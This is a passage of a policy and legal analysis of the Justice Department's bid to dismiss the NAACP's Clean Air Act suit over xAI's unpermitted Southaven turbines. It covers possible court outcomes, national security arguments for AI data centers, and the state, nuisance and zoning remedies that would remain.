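That helps xAI on whether the turbines should stop now, but not on whether the company needed permits. It gives even less support to the government's claim that it can end the suit. Congress put a time limit on each of the Clean Air Act's exemptions and required a specific finding first. If Judge Brown let the turbines run until a fixed date because the evidence showed a military need, her order would resemble those exemptions. A dismissal with prejudice would have no end date, and the department says she would not need to review the reasons for it.

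## Could the same argument protect other AI data centers from pollution law?

The argument could protect almost any AI data center, even one without a military customer, if the Justice Department wins the power to dismiss citizen suits. Judge Brown refused it that power on October 19, 2026. If national security matters only when a judge decides whether to shut a plant down, the argument would mostly help data centers that run current military systems, mainly by giving them more time.

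### What have critics and supporters said?

The Next Web's *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*, an opinion piece from June 2026, describes national security as a "universal solvent" that "dissolves environmental law". Its warning is about xAI and Musk, not AI data centers in general. The piece also notes that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance inside the United States. This suggests that some AI companies could not expect the Pentagon to swear in court that their power plants were vital.

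Others have warned about data centers and polluters well beyond Memphis. In a statement published by the NAACP, Kym Meyer, litigation director of the Southern Environmental Law Center, said the government's filing could allow "large-scale pay-to-pollute corruption". Her fear is plausible mainly because the department says no judge may review its reasons for ending a suit.

David Uhlmann, who worked at the Justice Department and later led the EPA's enforcement office, made a similar point in Environmental Protection Network's *Trump DOJ Asks Court for Executive Veto Over Citizen Clean Air Lawsuits* (2026). He said the department would turn the right to sue into "a permission slip the Executive Branch can revoke", and that any administration could use the power for its favored industries. The network, a group of more than 750 former EPA staff, adds that the theory could put pressure on private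 suits over civil rights, fair housing and antitrust. This warning goes further than the motion, because the department generally accepts private suits for personal relief, such as back pay.

Law firms that advise industry describe the stakes similarly, although some of their clients would benefit from a government win. Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) says such a win would let the government override citizen opposition to a project "regardless of the merits of the environmental claims". Greenberg Traurig expects that even a limited victory might encourage the department to step in wherever the EPA has accepted a company's view that it needs no permit. In the trade press, Bigica (2026) told turbine makers that the outcome could shape permitting practice in their industry.

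The most sympathetic outside reading of the motion comes from Coleman (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. In *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*, Coleman argues that a large energy project needs dozens of approvals and that any one court or agency can stop it. Developers of wind, solar and storage projects often wait years to connect to the grid, and they abandon more than 80 percent of their projects before getting permission. In this view, the motion clears "one small roadblock" for a company that has decided not to wait.

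Coleman is right that a citizen suit is one obstacle among many, but the NAACP can win its suit only by proving that xAI broke the law, whereas a zoning board can reject a lawful project. A power to dismiss such suits would therefore most help companies that have violated the Clean Air Act or fear that a judge would rule that they have. Companies that comply would also benefit, since even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend and can frighten lenders.

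Nor does Coleman predict that the department will win. He too considers its case weaker than the one the government won in *Polansky*.

### Who would gain from each possible ruling?

Suppose three companies each build a gas plant like the one in Southaven, without permits, to power an AI data center. The first company's data center runs classified models for the military. The second company has a minor defense contract, and the third has no military customer. The table shows what each company would gain from four possible outcomes in the higher courts.

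| Outcome | Runs classified military models | Minor defense contract | No military customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government may dismiss any citizen suit | Safe from citizen suits if the administration helps | The same | The same |
| Citizen suits are unconstitutional | Safe from citizen suits | The same | The same |
| Security counts only in setting remedies | More time, or permission to run some turbines | Probably little | Probably nothing |
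| The government and xAI lose on every point | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

#### If the government can dismiss any citizen suit

The three companies would depend equally on the administration's goodwill. The reasons the U.S. Department of Justice gave in June already cover a data center with no military role. It told the court that the NAACP's claims threaten "artificial-intelligence innovation, plus the energy needed to power it". It added in the next sentence that cutting off Grok's power "also threatens national security". A company that makes advertising videos with AI could rely on the first statement.

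But the protection would be hard to plan around. The department would have to intervene in each case, and a President who disliked the company or data centers could decline. Gas plants run for decades, so a lender would have to consider what the next administration might do. The right to drop a case under Rule 41 also expires once the defendant answers the complaint, so a company that wanted help would have good reason to delay its answer while it lobbied Washington.

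A court could also rule for the government more narrowly, letting it end suits only where regulators had told the company it needed no permit. Greenberg Traurig argues that this would stretch enforcement discretion, which normally means declining to punish a violation, not deciding that the company had no duty to comply. Such a ruling would favor data centers in states with friendly regulators. It might also backfire, because an EPA decision firm enough to block a citizen suit might be firm enough for neighbors to challenge directly in an appeals court.

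#### If citizen suits are unconstitutional

This outcome would benefit all polluters, with or without the administration's help. Judge Brown rejected the argument on October 30, but other defendants are unlikely to give it up. Beveridge & Diamond report that the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, has made related arguments in a Clean Water Act suit against the city of Springfield, Tennessee. If a court accepted those arguments in that case or a similar one, AI companies would benefit from a precedent that had nothing to do with AI or the military. A ruling limited to fines would help them much less.

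#### If the government and xAI lose

The October rulings come closest to this outcome, though Judge Brown has yet to decide how much national security should matter in deciding whether to order the turbines stopped. Her rulings do not bind any other judge, even in Mississippi. The department can file the same motion in the next data center suit, and another judge could rule differently. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities* calls the NAACP's suit a "likely harbinger" of more such suits.

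### How much would the three data centers gain from a security claim?

If judges weigh national security only when they set remedies, the owner has to show what the military would lose if this particular plant stopped running. The three companies would fare very differently under that test.

#### A data center that runs classified military models

This owner would have a better case than xAI has made so far. If officers are using a model on computers in the building, a power cut would interrupt their work at once. An officer could name the system that would go down and say how long restoring it elsewhere would take. That is close to the evidence the Navy gave in *Winter*, and a judge would probably defer to it.

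She would not have to defer on the whole plant, however. Suppose the site needs 500 megawatts and its classified computers use 25, far more than the earlier estimate for the military's reported use of Grok. That is

25 ÷ 500 = 5 percent

of the load, which two turbines of Southaven's average size could supply. The judge could let those two run until the company had permits and order the rest to stop. The neighbors would still breathe some exhaust from unpermitted turbines, but much less.

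The owner might answer that the classified work depends on the rest of the site for cooling, networks or staff, or that the military needs room to expand in a war. Stanley made a version of the second argument when he wrote, according to The Next Web, that xAI's data centers were well placed to provide a critical surge in capacity during an armed conflict. This is a fair reason to keep spare computers available, but a much weaker reason to run unpermitted turbines all year, since a judge could allow extra generation in an emergency.

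#### A data center whose owner has a minor defense contract

A rule that protected every defense contractor would cover much of the industry. It would include the four AI companies that won Pentagon awards in July 2025, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which have shared a Pentagon cloud-computing contract with Google since 2022. Most of the companies building the largest data centers sell mainly to civilians, unlike the specialist military suppliers Palantir and Anduril. Those two each took in more than $900 million in defense revenue in 2025, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

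The contract would prove little by itself. A judge would want to know whether the military work runs in the building at issue, and whether the owner could move it. A cloud company with dozens of sites would struggle to argue that it couldn't move the work. Its contract might also be small compared with the project it was supposed to protect. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under xAI's 2025 contract, which is 1 percent of the $20 billion that xAI is reportedly investing in Southaven.

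If courts accepted any military contract as enough to support the national security argument, companies would have an incentive to sign one for the legal protection. That protection could be worth more to a company than the revenue from selling a few chatbot licenses to an Army office.

#### A data center with no military customer

Here the owner would have only the general claim that the United States must stay ahead in AI. The President has made staying ahead federal policy, and a judge could give that some weight as part of the public interest. But in *Winter*, the Supreme Court deferred to officers who explained how specific limits would affect specific exercises. A judge could not learn from a broad statement about technological leadership what the country would lose if one company trained its next model six months late.

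This owner could still argue hardship. If hospitals used its software, for example, the judge should consider the effect on their patients. This is an ordinary public-interest argument, and a bakery or a steel mill could make a similar one.

### Has the government invoked security for other AI infrastructure?

The xAI case is the only one in Arnold & Porter's August 2026 survey of data center lawsuits in which the government raises national security. Outside the courts, the Trump administration has linked AI, energy and security in several documents. The table lists these documents and recent steps to ease environmental rules for data centers, though agencies may have justified some of those steps on grounds other than security.

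| Measure | What it does | Does it change environmental law? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14156 (January 2025) | Declares a national energy emergency | No, but agencies can use emergency powers they already have |
| Executive Order 14179 (January 2025) | Makes US "global AI dominance" federal policy | No |
| Executive Order 14318 (July 2025) | Tells agencies to speed up permits for data centers | Not until agencies act |
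| EPA enforcement memo (December 2025) | Tells staff to consider executive orders | No, but it may affect whom the EPA pursues |
| Army Corps of Engineers permits (January 2026) | Name data centers in streamlined Clean Water Act permits | Yes |
| EPA turbine rule (January 2026) | Loosens national limits for smaller temporary turbines | Yes |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Criticizes delays in the military's adoption of AI | No |
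| EPA proposal (July 2026) | Would end required public notice for permits for smaller sources | Only if the EPA adopts it |
| EPA acid rain guidance (July 2026) | Says the Acid Rain Program does not cover off-grid plants serving data centers | No, it interprets existing rules |

Executive Order 14318 has the broadest reach. Data centers that protect national security qualify for help under the order, but other large projects do too, so a developer needs no military customer. The order directs agencies to exclude more data center projects from federal environmental review and calls on the EPA to revise its rules on air, water and toxic substances. But a President cannot waive the Clean Air Act's permit requirements by executive order, and neither this order nor the two from January 2025 would give xAI a defense.

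Changes by the agencies could matter more to the next data center. Arnold & Porter describes an EPA effort to let companies start building the non-emitting parts of a plant before they have an air permit. A developer could then pour foundations and put up a data hall, but still could not lawfully install the turbines. The change therefore wouldn't have excused what the NAACP says xAI did. The firm warns that opponents may challenge these reforms in court, which makes it risky for developers to rely on them.

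The December 2025 memo may have the largest practical effect for now. The Justice Department quotes its statement that "enforcement activities must properly consider Executive Orders". If EPA staff take that as a reason not to enforce the law against data centers, citizen suits would become the main federal check on those facilities, and the department wants the power to end such suits.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. According to The Next Web, the bill would keep humans in control of the most consequential military decisions and ban AI from some uses, such as nuclear weapons. Those provisions would not affect how a data center gets its electricity.

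The administration has also used security to stop energy projects. Coleman cites its orders to halt work on offshore wind farms that already had permits. In January 2026, federal judges let several of those projects resume while they sued. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program also places the xAI motion within a wider turn toward national security justifications in unusual contexts. The wind farm orders should worry AI companies, because a future administration could just as easily make security claims against data centers if it wanted fewer of them, perhaps citing foreign investors or the strain on the grid.

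### What enforcement would remain?

Even if the government won the power to dismiss citizen suits, it could not end every case against a data center. State officials and neighbors could still sue under state law, and a later administration could bring its own federal case. Most of these options don't depend on who a data center's customers are, so they would apply to all three data centers.

#### State enforcement

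A state can enforce its own air rules in its own courts, where the Clean Air Act gives the Justice Department no right to join the case and drop it. But Mississippi supports xAI, and other states that compete for data centers may be just as reluctant to sue them. A data center's legal risk would therefore depend heavily on its location, and companies could consider that when choosing a site.

A neighboring state would have fewer options. Tennessee could bring a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act over exhaust from Southaven, and Beveridge & Diamond note that states and local governments have sometimes brought such suits. But the department's argument applies to them as well, so the department could ask a judge to dismiss the case over Tennessee's objection.

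#### Nuisance suits

Neighbors can sue under state law when a plant unreasonably interferes with the use of their homes. The class action over noise in Southaven is one such case. Arnold & Porter say it has more than 10,000 proposed members, who also claim negligence and emotional distress. Unlike the NAACP, these residents can win money for themselves.

The Clean Air Act probably doesn't block residents' state-law claims. In *Merrick v. Diageo* (2015), which the Justice Department's brief cites on a different point, the Sixth Circuit let people in Kentucky bring such claims against a whiskey company whose vapors fed a black fungus on their property. The court held that the Act does not displace claims under the law of the state where the pollution starts. People in Memphis would therefore have to use Mississippi law to sue over the Southaven turbines.

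In a nuisance suit, the plaintiffs must prove that the plant harmed them, which is much harder than showing that it had no permit. A judge may also weigh the plant's usefulness, so the operator of a military data center could raise national security again. The operator could also try to claim the immunity that military contractors sometimes have, but the Supreme Court has tied that defense to equipment built to government-approved specifications. The claim would be weak unless the Pentagon had approved the turbines' specifications.

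Oregon residents sued Amazon, saying that wastewater from data center cooling had added to nitrate pollution in their drinking water. They brought claims under the citizen-suit provision of the federal hazardous waste law, and for negligence, trespass and nuisance under Oregon law. A judge has given preliminary approval to a settlement reportedly worth $20.5 million. If the government could have dismissed the federal claim, the residents would still have had the state claims, though perhaps with less bargaining power.

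#### Permit and zoning challenges

When a company applies for a permit, opponents can challenge the permit before a state board or in a state court. If the company never applies, as the NAACP alleges, they have no permit to challenge. The EPA's proposal to drop public notice would also make some challenges harder, because neighbors might learn of a permit only after the deadline to contest it.

Local land-use rules can stop a data center before anyone installs a turbine. A Virginia court threw out three rezonings for data centers because the county had advertised the proposed ordinances before residents could inspect them. In Minnesota, an appeals court found that a city had not justified its decision to skip a full environmental review. Local governments adopted 80 moratoria on data centers in June 2026, compared with 59 in all of 2025, according to a tracker cited by Arnold & Porter. The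 military could avoid local zoning if it built its own data center on federal land, but a private owner with a defense contract generally could not.

#### A later administration's EPA

The EPA will keep its own powers whatever happens to citizen suits. The U.S. Department of Justice lists them in its June brief. The agency can order a company to comply, impose fines and go to court, and some violations are crimes. The EPA can also block construction of a plant that a state has approved, as the Supreme Court held in 2004 in a case from Alaska.

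The government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties. xAI had its first turbines in Southaven by August 1, 2025, so that period would start to expire in August 2030. The next President takes office in January 2029, so a new EPA would have about a year and a half to sue over those turbines and a little longer for later ones. The temporary turbines should have been removed long before then, leaving fines as the main remedy. xAI would point out that both the state and the previous administration had supported it.

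A win for the Justice Department might also prevent a later administration from enforcing the law. Under the Clean Air Act, a judgment in a citizen suit does not bind the United States if it was not a party. In Southaven, the government joined as a plaintiff and asked the court to dismiss the whole case with prejudice. If it had succeeded, xAI could have told a later administration that the United States had already given up its claims over these turbines. A court might have rejected that defense because the government had brought no claim of its own to give up. If the defense worked, a friendly administration could protect a data center from later administrations as well as from its neighbors, though only for violations that the dismissed suit covered.
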